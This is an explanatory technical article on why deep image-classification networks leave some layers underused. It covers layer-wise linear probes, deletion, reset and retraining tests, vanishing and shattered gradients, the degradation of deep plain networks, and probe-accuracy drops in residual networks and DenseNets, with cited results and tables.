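# Why deep networks leave late layers underused: evidence from layer-wise probing and ablation

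## What it means for a layer to be underused, and how it is measured

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the label "cat", through a long series of steps called layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the layer's weights), adds a constant to each result and replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's features, which are the input to the next layer. A network's depth is its number of layers. During the 2010s, the best image classifiers grew from fewer than ten layers to more than a hundred.

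Some trained networks contain long runs of layers, often towards the output, that contribute little to the answer. "Underused" is a broad term for such layers, and its exact meaning depends on the test used to identify them. Researchers can test whether a layer matters in at least four ways, and the same layer can seem unimportant on one test and essential on another.

### The networks and their training

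Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks that classify images. A convolution slides a small filter, commonly 3 × 3 positions, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a grid called a feature map. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, or channels, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps. Because each filter combines neighbouring positions, the square of the original image that can influence one position (its receptive field) grows from layer to layer. At intervals the network also halves the grid's height and width, usually while doubling the number of channels. At the end it averages each channel over the grid and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the averages. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

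In a plain network, such as the VGG family of 11 to 19 layers, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced an alternative, the residual network or ResNet, which groups its layers into blocks of two or three. Each block computes

y = x + f(x),

where x is the block's input and f(x) is the output of its layers. The path that carries x around those layers is a skip connection. If f(x) is close to zero, the block hands on its input almost unchanged.

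Training starts from random weights. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of small batches of images. Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, starting from the output. The loss depends directly only on the last layer's output, so any useful structure in the middle layers is a by-product. Because all layers train at once, each one adapts to what its neighbours produce.

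### Four tests

A linear probe is a small classifier attached to one layer of a trained network. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. From the layer's features h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has a row of weights and b a constant for each class. An experimenter fits W and b to the same labels as the network but blocks gradients from flowing back into the network, so it does not change. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Probe accuracy on test images measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes using only that layer's features. If the probe at layer 16 does no better than the probe at layer 8, the layers in between have not made the classes easier to separate linearly.

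Probe accuracy measures how easily a probe can extract the class from a layer's output, not how much information the output contains. No layer can add information about the image that its input lacked. If a layer's output Z depends on the image X only through the layer's input Y, then the mutual information I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y). Yet in a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The later layers had put the same information, or less of it, into a more usable form. A rise in probe accuracy also doesn't prove that training improved the layer. In a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

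A cruder method is to delete a layer or block from the trained network and measure accuracy without retraining. This tests whether the rest of the network, as trained, can do without that layer. In a residual network, deletion replaces y = x + f(x) with y = x. In a plain network, the layers on either side of the gap must have matching sizes, so Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels throughout. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, removing any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance, while most blocks of a 110-layer ResNet could be removed individually with no noticeable loss.

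Resetting a layer means restoring its weights to their values before training while keeping all the other layers as trained. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) devised this test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* to show whether a layer's training matters to the finished network. They also tried a harsher variant with fresh random weights. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, fresh random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance, whereas the original random weights did no harm in any layer but the first. The other layers had trained alongside those original weights, so a layer may be essential as a fixed random transformation even though its own training was dispensable. The test also covers only one layer at a time, and Zhang and colleagues found that layers that can be reset individually without serious harm to the network generally cannot be reset together without it.

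The last test is to train a shorter network from scratch, to see whether the task and training recipe need so many layers. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, removed the final layers that appeared idle from a 19-layer VGG and trained the shortened network from scratch on CIFAR-10. Parameters fell from about 20.2 million to 2.4 million, and accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35%. This is strong evidence that the original design had more layers than it needed, but weaker evidence about what the removed layers did, because the shorter network's layers learn afresh and may take over work that the same layers in the original left to later ones.

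### How the tests can disagree

A toy network with two features shows the problem. Suppose that after some layer the images of class A lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and those of class B at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The next layer only rotates the plane by 90 degrees, sending (a, b) to (−b, a). The final classifier then predicts class A whenever the second coordinate is positive, and is always correct.

A probe before the rotation separates the classes perfectly by the sign of the first coordinate, and a probe after it does so by the sign of the second. Probes do equally well before and after any invertible linear map R, because if a probe with weights W separates the classes before the layer, one with weights WR⁻¹ separates them after it. The layer therefore contributes nothing by the probe test. But if the layer is deleted, the classifier receives the unrotated points and still uses the second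 coordinate, which is 1 or −1 regardless of class. Accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, so the layer is vital by the deletion test. A shorter network trained without the layer would learn to use the first coordinate and reach 100%, so the layer is unnecessary if the network can be retrained.

The result of resetting a layer depends on its random starting value. If the layer began training as a rotation by any angle between about 27 and 153 degrees, the reset leaves every point on the correct side. If it began at 0 degrees, the reset does the same damage as deleting the layer, and if it began at −90 degrees, every answer comes out wrong.

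Real networks behave in much the same way. When Veit and colleagues removed any single layer from a VGG network, the network failed, which they attributed to the drastic change in the input to all subsequent layers. The failure is weak evidence of how much any one layer had improved the features. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) ran several of the tests on VGG-19 networks and CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy levelled off after roughly the first seven or eight layers, the weights of the later layers moved little during training, and shorter networks trained from scratch performed about as well. Yet accuracy fell badly when they reset those later layers (apparently all at once).

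The difficulty of the task also matters. Zhang and colleagues studied every residual block except the first in each stage of a 152-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the full network had an error of 8.54%. Resetting one of these blocks gave 8.74% on average, and training a network without any of them gave 9.23%. On ImageNet, the same three errors were 31.74%, 32.42% and 41.50%. Almost any single block therefore looks unused on ImageNet, but training without any of them raises the error by nearly ten percentage points.

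### What a probe's design does to its reading

Of the four tests, the probe produces the most data, since researchers can fit one at every layer, but it also leaves them the most choices. The main difficulty is the number of features. A feature map of 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 channels contains 200,704 features, so a probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need about 200 million weights. With so many weights and only 1.28 million training images, the probe can overfit by memorising the images, and its score is then a poor measure of the features. Early layers of some networks have millions of features. Researchers therefore reduce the number of features first, and the method they use affects the curve of probe accuracy across layers.

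Keeping a random subset is the simplest method. For Inception v3, a convolutional network with parallel branches, Alain and Bengio gave every probe the same budget of 1,000 random features. One layer might have 4,000 features to start with and another 426,320, so the budget favoured the small layers, and they conceded that no fair solution existed. (The distortion was milder than it sounds, because 13 of the 17 probes sat on layers with more than 100,000 features.)

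The ResNet-50 probe used global pooling, which averages each channel over the whole grid into one number and so discards position. Little is lost in a late layer, where each position already reflects most of the image, but in an early layer the average combines edges at the top left and bottom right, which mean different things. Global pooling also gave the probe 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. Some of the improvement with depth may come from this wider input rather than from better features, although it is hard to say how much.

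Richter and colleagues compared ways of shrinking the maps on two versions of ResNet18 that had no idle tail. They rejected random subsets because these might add noise. Reducing each map to a single sampled pixel destroyed a pattern that was visible at every other size, while average pooling preserved it better. They chose to average down to a 4 × 4 grid, which leaves 16,384 features in the example above. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, pooled to 2 × 2 for convolutional networks and pooled globally for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Stronger shrinking generally lowers the scores, and lowers those of early layers most, so the absolute heights of probe curves can't be compared across studies, though their shapes are more reliable.

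Probe results also depend on where the probe is placed. A probe inside a residual block measures the features before the skip connection adds the block's input back in, so its accuracy can drop sharply even though the network as a whole has lost nothing. The choice of threshold matters too. Effective depth, a common summary, is the share of layers a network needs to reach a chosen percentage of its final accuracy. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, Masarczyk and colleagues found that probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29, so raising the threshold by three percentage points increases the share of its depth the network appears to use from 58% to 85%.

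### Five explanations and what they predict

The oldest candidate explanation is the vanishing gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by another factor at each layer as it moves from output to input, so if most of these factors are smaller than one, little of the signal reaches the layers near the input. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient along a single path in a trained ResNet shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. If this is the cause, anything that keeps the signal strong should help, such as careful starting weights, normalisation of each layer's output or skip connections.

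The simplest vanishing-gradient account predicts idle early layers, because gradients shrink towards the input and the last layers, next to the loss, receive the strongest signal. It does not explain idle late layers. Those would require gradients that grow on the way back, so that early layers change a lot and late layers hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results but doubted it. It should produce a gradual transition, whereas they saw a sharp break after the first layer, and the distance a layer's weights had moved did not obviously track how well the layer withstood a reset.

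Redundancy means that the network has more layers than the task needs, or that several layers do overlapping work. In a plain network the surplus layers would plausibly collect at the end, after the classes have become separable, while in a residual network they could be scattered among the blocks. Their number should grow as layers are added and shrink as the task gets harder. The remedy is a shorter network, which should perform just as well.

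Under-training is the claim that the idle layers could help but have not learned to, for one of two reasons. Training may have stopped too soon, in which case more iterations should fix the problem. Or training may have run long enough for the rest of the network but changed these layers too little, in which case more iterations will not help and the updates themselves would have to change, for instance through a higher learning rate for those layers. He and colleagues trained plain networks three times longer and found that the deeper ones still did worse than shallower ones, which is evidence against the first explanation but does not rule out the second. Under either explanation, the idle layers should be wherever learning has lagged. Small weight changes alone are poor evidence of under-training, since a layer with nothing useful to learn would also change little.

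The fourth explanation is a mismatch between network and image size. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Size Matters* that a layer in a plain network stops helping when its input already has a receptive field larger than the image, because the layer can no longer combine new parts of the image. The underused layers should then run from a specific layer, called the border layer, to the end of the convolutional part. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021) stress in *Should You Go Deeper?* that the border layer can be computed before training. Enlarging the images should make these layers useful, even if it adds no detail, and so should a design whose receptive field grows more slowly.

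The last explanation is compression driven by the training objective. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network pulls images of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, even after a linear rule can separate them. Masarczyk and colleagues propose that the early layers (the extractor) build separable features and the late layers (the tunnel) compress them until the number of independent directions falls to about the number of classes. If so, the underused layers should come late, starting where the classes become separable, and probe accuracy on a different dataset (out-of-distribution accuracy) should decline across them. A more demanding objective should leave fewer layers underused. Consistent with this, Harun and colleagues found across 64 trained networks that more classes, higher resolution and varied copies of the training images all weakened the effect, while the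 ratio of parameters to training images played a minor role. This last result is hard to reconcile with the redundancy explanation if redundancy simply means having many parameters.

The location of the idle layers distinguishes the vanishing gradient from the other four explanations but does little to distinguish those four from one another, since each can place the idle layers near the output. Removing the last layers is not decisive either, because redundancy, size mismatch and compression all imply that a shorter network should do about as well. Experiments that change one condition and keep the depth fixed are more informative. For example, enlarging the images without adding detail should make the late layers useful again if size is the problem, but there is no obvious reason it should if the network simply has more layers than it needs for ten classes.

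## Plain networks that get worse when layers are added

In 2015, He and colleagues trained plain networks at several depths and found that performance got worse beyond a certain depth. They called this the degradation problem, and it led them to the residual network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still attributes it to vanishing gradients, although He and colleagues thought that unlikely.

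### Higher error on the training images

The CIFAR-10 networks had 6n + 2 layers: a first convolution, three stages of 2n layers each, and a final classifier. The stages had grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, with 16, 32 and 64 channels. Setting n to 3, 5, 7 and 9 gives 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. Each plain network had a residual counterpart with a skip connection around every pair of layers. Where the number of channels rises, the skip connection fills the new channels with zeros, so the two networks have the same number of weights. Every convolution had batch normalization, which brings each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the current batch of images and then applies a learned scale and shift.

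The deeper plain networks made more errors on both the test and training images. Overfitting can't explain the higher training error, because an overfitted network does well on the images it has memorised. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had the lower training error. The error rates below are for images outside the training set. He and colleagues published curves but no final figures for the plain CIFAR-10 networks of 20 to 56 layers.

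| Dataset | Layers | Plain network, error (%) | Residual network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| ImageNet | 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | curve only | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | curve only | 7.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 44 | curve only | 7.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | curve only | 6.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | above 60 | 6.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1202 | none reported | 7.93 |

In ImageNet residual networks with three-layer blocks, error fell with depth, from 22.85% at 50 layers to 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. At 18 layers, skip connections sped up early training but made almost no difference to the final error.

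The failure of the plain networks is odd because a deeper network can always imitate a shallower one. If 36 layers that copy their input are inserted into a trained 20-layer network, the resulting 56-layer network fits the training images as well as the original. A convolution copies its input when each filter has a 1 at its centre for its own channel and zeros everywhere else. The rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, then changes nothing, because the features coming out of the previous rectifier are already zero or positive. Batch normalization can undo its own effect by learning the channel's original mean and spread, apart from small differences between batches. A good 56-layer solution therefore exists, but gradient descent did not find it.

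Unlike the deeper plain networks, the 1202-layer residual network trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%. It still did worse on test images than the 110-layer residual network, whose test error averaged 6.61% over five runs. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

### How a gradient vanishes

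Write hₖ for the features that layer k produces and gₖ for the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. The layer's Jacobian, Jₖ, is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i of hₖ changes with feature j of hₖ₋₁. The chain rule gives

gₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀ gₖ,

and repeating this step back from the last layer, m, gives

gₖ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ₊₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₘᵀ gₘ.

The gradient for the weights of layer k is proportional to gₖ, so the layer learns slowly if gₖ is small. If every Jacobian shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its length, only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of that length is left after 50 layers. If every Jacobian instead stretches it by a factor of 1.1, the gradient grows about 117-fold, which is the opposite problem of exploding gradients.

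How much each layer scales the gradient depends on its weights and activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has a slope of at most 1/4. In a 30-layer sigmoid network in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the gradient at the first layer was 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁹ times the gradient at the last, or a factor of roughly 0.23 per layer. When each layer instead added 0.3 times its output to its input, the ratio was 1.05. A block with a skip connection has the Jacobian I + F, where I is the identity matrix and F is the Jacobian of the block's own layers, so part of the gradient passes back unchanged through the skip connection.

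The rectifier shrinks gradients less than the sigmoid does, because its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. With random starting weights, about half of the features are zero, which would halve the squared length of the gradient at every layer. Starting the weights with variance 2/N, where N is the number of features in a layer, offsets this halving. He and colleagues initialized all their networks this way.

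### Why He and colleagues doubted this explanation

The plain networks in "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" were trained with the two standard precautions against vanishing gradients, careful weight initialization and batch normalization. He et al. reported that the gradients flowing back had healthy norms, though they gave no figures. They also noted that the 34-layer plain network still reached competitive accuracy, so gradient descent was working to some extent. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. Tripling the training time didn't cure the problem, but that doesn't refute their guess, since an exponentially slow process could need far more.

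Networks whose gradients actually vanish tend to fail outright. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports on 192 plain convolutional networks, of which 18 had gradients of exactly zero at every layer. All 18 had 32 layers and used a sine function in place of the rectifier. Their test loss stayed between 2.34 and 2.77, worse than the 2.30 that comes from guessing among ten classes. The 34-layer network of He and colleagues, by contrast, clearly learned, with an error of 28.54% on 1,000 classes. Their 110-layer plain network came closer to outright failure.

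Later theory weakens the argument from healthy gradient norms. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that batch normalization itself makes gradients explode in plain, fully connected networks with random weights. With rectifiers and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer going backward, so its length grows about 14,000-fold over 50 layers. The first training step then inflates the weights near the input. Batch normalization cancels the overall scale of the weights, so these larger weights get smaller gradients from then on. In shallower networks the gradients settle at similar sizes across layers, which took about ten epochs (passes through the training images) in a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-100. In the paper's MNIST tests, networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch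 size, apparently because the layers near the input hardly moved after the first step.

Yang and colleagues' theory covers very wide, fully connected networks, so it can't establish what went wrong in a 34-layer convolutional one. But it implies that gradient norms can look healthy shortly after training begins even if the gradients were badly scaled at the start.

### What the residual blocks do

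To address this, He and colleagues changed what the layers have to learn. Suppose a pair of layers should ideally compute H(x). A plain pair has to learn H(x) directly, whereas a residual block only has to learn f(x) = H(x) − x. If copying the input is best, the block can push its weights towards zero, while the plain pair has to reproduce the input using two rectified layers. Exact copying is unlikely to be best in practice, but small corrections to the input might be.

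If so, blocks in a trained network should produce small outputs. He and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each layer's output in their CIFAR-10 networks, after batch normalization and before the rectifier or the addition. Residual networks generally had smaller outputs than plain ones, and their outputs shrank as depth increased from 20 to 56 to 110 layers, so each layer in a deeper residual network changed the signal less.

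This measurement gives only the size of a block's output, but a block's influence depends on that size relative to the signal carried by the skip connection, so the measurement alone doesn't show that the blocks have little to do. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found that this relative size is small before training begins. In their analysis, each block with batch normalization adds a variance of about 1 to the signal. The signal entering block b therefore has a variance of about b, and the block contributes about 1/(b + 1) of the variance of the sum, which is half at the first block and about 1% at the hundredth.

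They then tested whether small block outputs make very deep residual networks trainable. They removed batch normalization and multiplied each block's output by a learned number, α. On CIFAR-10, 1000-layer networks that started with α = 0 reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.6% with batch normalization. Networks of 100 and 1000 layers that started with α = 1 failed to train at any learning rate. So a block's small output may be partly a result of how deep residual networks need to start training, rather than a sign that the block is unnecessary. Small outputs can also add up. In He and colleagues' residual networks, the error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers (nine blocks) to 6.43% with 110 layers (54 blocks).

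### Gradients that keep their size but stop agreeing

A gradient can keep its length and still be of little use if it points in a different direction for every image. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this is why deep plain networks train badly even with good starting weights and batch normalization.

To isolate the effect, they used random, untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 rectified linear units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually across the inputs, like a random walk. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input barely predicted the derivative at the next. They measured this with the autocorrelation, the correlation between derivatives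 at inputs a given distance apart, averaged over 20 runs. A 50-layer residual network fell between the two.

Each component of the gradient at one layer is a weighted sum over the N features of the next layer, counting only those that are active (above zero). The weights have variance 2/N. For a single input, half the features are active, so each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × 2/N × 1/2 = 1. For two different inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a quarter of the features are active for both, and their simulations support this on average for networks with batch normalization. Each layer then multiplies the covariance between the two gradients by N × 2/N × 1/4 = 1/2. Because the variance stays constant, the correlation also halves at every layer, falling to about 0.1% after ten layers and less than one part in ten million after 24.

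Adding skip connections changes the factor per layer from 1/2 to 3/4, so the correlation still decays exponentially. If batch normalization is also added, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalization, the formula gives a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's output is first multiplied by 0.1.

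Training suffers because it averages gradients over a batch, and the average of 256 uncorrelated gradients is only about a sixteenth as long as it would be if they were identical. Balduzzi and colleagues looked for uncorrelated gradients in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, with batch normalization and batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the effective rank of the matrix of gradients for each batch, which is low when the gradients mostly share a direction and high when they spread out evenly. The effective rank, relative to that of a matrix of random numbers, rose much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones. The average gradient also shrank faster in plain networks, relative to the variation among gradients in the batch.

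All of this describes networks at the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training and left open how it affects training. Their main evidence that shattering matters is an experiment with starting weights that make a rectifier network behave like a linear one. Each layer passes on both ρ(x) and ρ(−x), where ρ is the rectifier, and the next layer applies W to one and −W to the other. The sum is Wρ(x) − Wρ(−x) = Wx. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so its gradients cannot shatter.

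"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) tested narrow networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10. Plain networks with ordinary initializations got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers the standard one fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear model. Plain networks with a "looks linear" initialization, which makes the network linear at the start of training, did about as well as residual networks. This supports the paper's explanation that gradients in deep plain networks come to resemble noise. But it doesn't isolate that cause, because the "looks linear" networks also used orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of a signal, and the networks they were compared with did not.

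### Later tests of the same question

Researchers have reproduced the degradation many times since these results appeared between 2015 and 2017, but its severity depends on more than depth. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) removed the skip connections from CIFAR-10 residual networks and plotted the loss around the trained weights along two random directions. The surface was smooth for 20 layers and very irregular for 56 and 110, and a 156-layer plain network did not train even at very low learning rates. But the irregularity went away when they gave the 56-layer networks two, four or eight times as many filters. He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had only 16 to 64 channels, so their 110-layer plain network may have failed so badly partly because it was narrow. However, two-dimensional plots of a loss that depends on millions of weights are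 weak evidence about causes.

Residual networks can also degrade when layers are added. In a simplified setting, *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that going from 32 to 44 layers raised training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since the 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate ten times lower than the others.

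A more direct test is to repair deep plain networks without adding skip connections. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, trace the difficulty of training these networks to how they transform distances. A deep network with random weights can map all its inputs to outputs whose distances no longer depend on the distances between the inputs. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, give a formula for how the similarity between two inputs changes with depth in wide networks with rectifiers and no batch normalization. Two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 have a similarity of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.68 after four and 0.99 after fifty, when their representations are nearly indistinguishable.

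Their remedy replaces the rectifier with one that lets negative values through at a reduced slope. They choose the slope before training so that two unrelated inputs end up with a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95, whatever the network's depth. They also compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales each step using an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The figures below are for ImageNet after 90 epochs.

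| Network | Optimiser | Accuracy, 50 layers (%) | Accuracy, 101 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, batch normalization | SGD | 72.6 | 43.4 |
| Plain, batch normalization | K-FAC | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| Plain, tailored rectifier | SGD | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| Plain, tailored rectifier | K-FAC | 74.6 | 74.2 |
| Residual, batch normalization | SGD | 76.3 | 77.9 |

The top row repeats He and colleagues' result seven years later and on a larger scale. The next three rows show that a better optimiser or a better starting point removes most of the damage, so the deep plain networks did not lack capacity. Yet in these runs the 51 extra layers improved the residual networks but not the repaired plain ones, where they mostly went from harmful to idle. Doubling the training time changed this only for the tailored rectifier with SGD, where accuracy rose from 72.3% at 50 layers to 73.8% at 101.

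Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, compared eight networks from three families, all with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Accuracy levelled off early in the plain VGG family, between 11 and 19 layers, while networks with skip connections or parallel branches continued to benefit from depth. They attribute the difference to gradient flow but treat their gradient measurements only as supporting evidence. Across the eight networks, accuracy correlated almost equally well with the number of layers (0.94) and with their estimate of the average path length through the network (0.93).

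### Networks that train well

He and colleagues compared whole networks trained from scratch, which is closest to the test of retraining without the layers in question. They found that added layers can raise training error in plain networks of a few dozen layers under a standard training recipe. Redundancy alone can't explain this, since surplus layers would have left the training error unchanged. But they did not probe, delete or reset individual layers of the plain networks, so it is unclear whether the problem was in the early layers, the late ones or all of them.

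The same trouble probably doesn't explain underused layers in shallower networks that train well, either. At 18 layers, He and colleagues' plain network was about as accurate as its residual counterpart, yet Masarczyk and colleagues found that the late layers of similarly deep VGG networks added little to probe accuracy. Shattered gradients, like vanishing ones, should do the most harm near the input rather than in late layers.

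The two cases may still be linked. If it is hard to train plain layers to copy their input, a late layer with nothing useful to add may not pass the features on intact. The network could still train well because the surrounding layers adapt, but a probe might separate the classes slightly less accurately after that layer than before it.

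## Stretches of depth where probe accuracy falls

In most trained image classifiers, probe accuracy rises steadily with depth. In the ResNet-50 described earlier, Alain and Bengio placed a probe after the addition in each block. The probe error was 0.94 after the first block and fell with depth except for one rise, from 0.76 to 0.77, which could have been much smaller before rounding. Training does not require this steady improvement, and Alain and Bengio thought the pattern deserved further study.

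In some networks, probe accuracy drops at a single layer, or stays low for dozens of layers, and then recovers. The usual interpretation is that the signal bypasses these layers through a skip connection. The evidence for this is good in one artificial network but weaker in ordinary image classifiers.

### A network with an idle first half

Alain and Bengio deliberately built a network that was too deep, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, to classify MNIST digits. They found that networks of this type began to fail at about 64 layers, and the 128-layer one did not train with ordinary methods. They then added a skip connection from the input to layer 64, which received the input concatenated with the output of layer 63, whereas a residual block would add the two. They expected the second half of the network to learn first and did not know whether the first half would follow.

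With the skip connection, ordinary gradient descent could train the network, but probes at every layer showed that layers 1 to 63 carried no useful signal, even after long training. The weights in those layers were not zero, so checking for tiny weights would not have revealed the problem. Checking the training loss would not have revealed it either.

This network is a poor model of idle late layers in an image classifier because it is not convolutional, its idle layers are the half nearest the input, and its skip connection spans 63 layers, whereas those in a ResNet span two or three. It does show that gradient descent can lower the loss while half the layers contribute nothing, and that probes can detect this.

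It is less clear why the first half stayed idle, but one clue comes from an experiment on untrained networks. Alain and Bengio drew 128 random numbers per example, labelled each example by the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, and passed the examples through 32 fully connected layers with random weights. A probe on the raw numbers made essentially no errors. Averaged over 100 such datasets, the probe error rose with depth towards 0.5, the rate for random guessing.

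Alain and Bengio concluded that very deep networks may fail to train because the last layers start out with useless features, so the gradients computed from those features are useless too. This differs from the vanishing gradient problem because the gradients could still be of normal size. In the 128-layer network, layer 64 received a clean copy of the input along with the initially scrambled output of layer 63, so gradient descent could easily lower the loss without using the first half of the network.

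Alain and Bengio also repaired the whole network by removing the long skip connection and attaching an extra classifier after every 16 layers, whose loss counted towards the total. All 128 layers then trained, although the final error was not impressive. The early layers could evidently learn when a loss was close enough, which suggests they had been under-trained. The result is also consistent with redundancy, because MNIST needs far fewer than 128 layers and the network lost little with half of them idle.

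### Sudden drops late in ResNet18 and ResNet34

Ordinary residual networks show a milder version of this. In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues trained the ImageNet version of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at the original 32 × 32 pixels. Probe accuracy rose over roughly the first two thirds of the network and then levelled off, but it fell sharply at the second convolutions of blocks 6 and 8. Both times it recovered by the next measurement, which for block 8, the last block, was the network's own accuracy. In ResNet34 the drops were so frequent that the late part of the curve zigzagged.

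In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter and colleagues reported that probe accuracy dropped only in layers after the border layer, where receptive fields already cover the whole image. They interpreted these layers as ones that the skip connections bypass, and cited the 128-layer MNIST network as a precedent.

Averaging in the probes does not explain the drops. The usual probes averaged each feature map down to a 4 × 4 grid, which might distort the result, but when Richter and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every position of the map, the two layers still did worse than their neighbours. The drops disappeared in a version of ResNet18 with less downsampling at the start. Its probe accuracy kept improving up to the final block, and the network's accuracy rose from 84.61% to 91.95%.

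The location of the two drops, at blocks 6 and 8, also makes sense if the blocks are numbered in order. ResNet18 has four stages of two blocks, and in the standard ImageNet design the first block of each later stage changes the size of the feature map, so its skip connection needs a convolution. Blocks 6 and 8 are the late blocks whose skip connections pass the input on unchanged.

How to interpret the drops depends on where the probes were placed. A ResNet18 block applies a convolution, batch normalization, a rectifier, a second convolution and another batch normalization, then adds its input to the result. Richter and colleagues fitted probes on the same layers for which they computed saturation, the share of directions in a layer's feature space needed to explain 99% of the variance. Delve, their published software for computing saturation, records the output of each convolution. It seems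 very likely that the probes used the same outputs, which come before both batch normalization and the addition.

The zigzag supports this. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter and colleagues noted that the first convolution of a block had the higher value and the second had the lower. The first convolution takes in the previous block's sum, which includes everything the skip connection carried. The second takes in only the first's output, so its probe measures the block's own contribution, f(x), rather than x + f(x). The smooth ResNet-50 curve therefore measures something different from the ragged ResNet18 curve, because the ResNet-50 probes came after the additions and could not have shown such drops.

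The drop is longer in a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy fell throughout the last block of an 18-layer DenseNet, though the network's final accuracy was much higher. Richter and colleagues concluded that the network skips the entire block. But each layer in the block adds only some new channels to those it received, so a probe on its output uses a fraction of the next layer's input.

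### How accuracy can fall and then recover

In a plain network, lost information cannot come back. Let Bₖ be the best accuracy that any classifier, however complicated, could reach from the features of layer k, and let Pₖ be the accuracy of a linear probe there. Pₖ cannot exceed Bₖ. Nor can Bₖ₊₁ exceed Bₖ, because a classifier at layer k could compute layer k + 1 for itself and then apply the best classifier from there. This is the data processing inequality in terms of accuracy. Suppose now that the probe scores 80% at layer k and 90% at layer k + 1. Then

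Bₖ ≥ Bₖ₊₁ ≥ Pₖ₊₁ = 90%,

so the features at layer k still held enough for 90%. The classes were merely less linearly separable there.

A small example shows how probe accuracy can fall and then recover. Four images lie on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first two belong to class A. A layer moves them to 1, 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Class A now occupies the two ends, so a single threshold gets at most three of the four images right. The next layer computes each image's distance from 2.5, which is 1.5 for both images of class A and 0.5 for the others, so a single threshold again classifies all four correctly.

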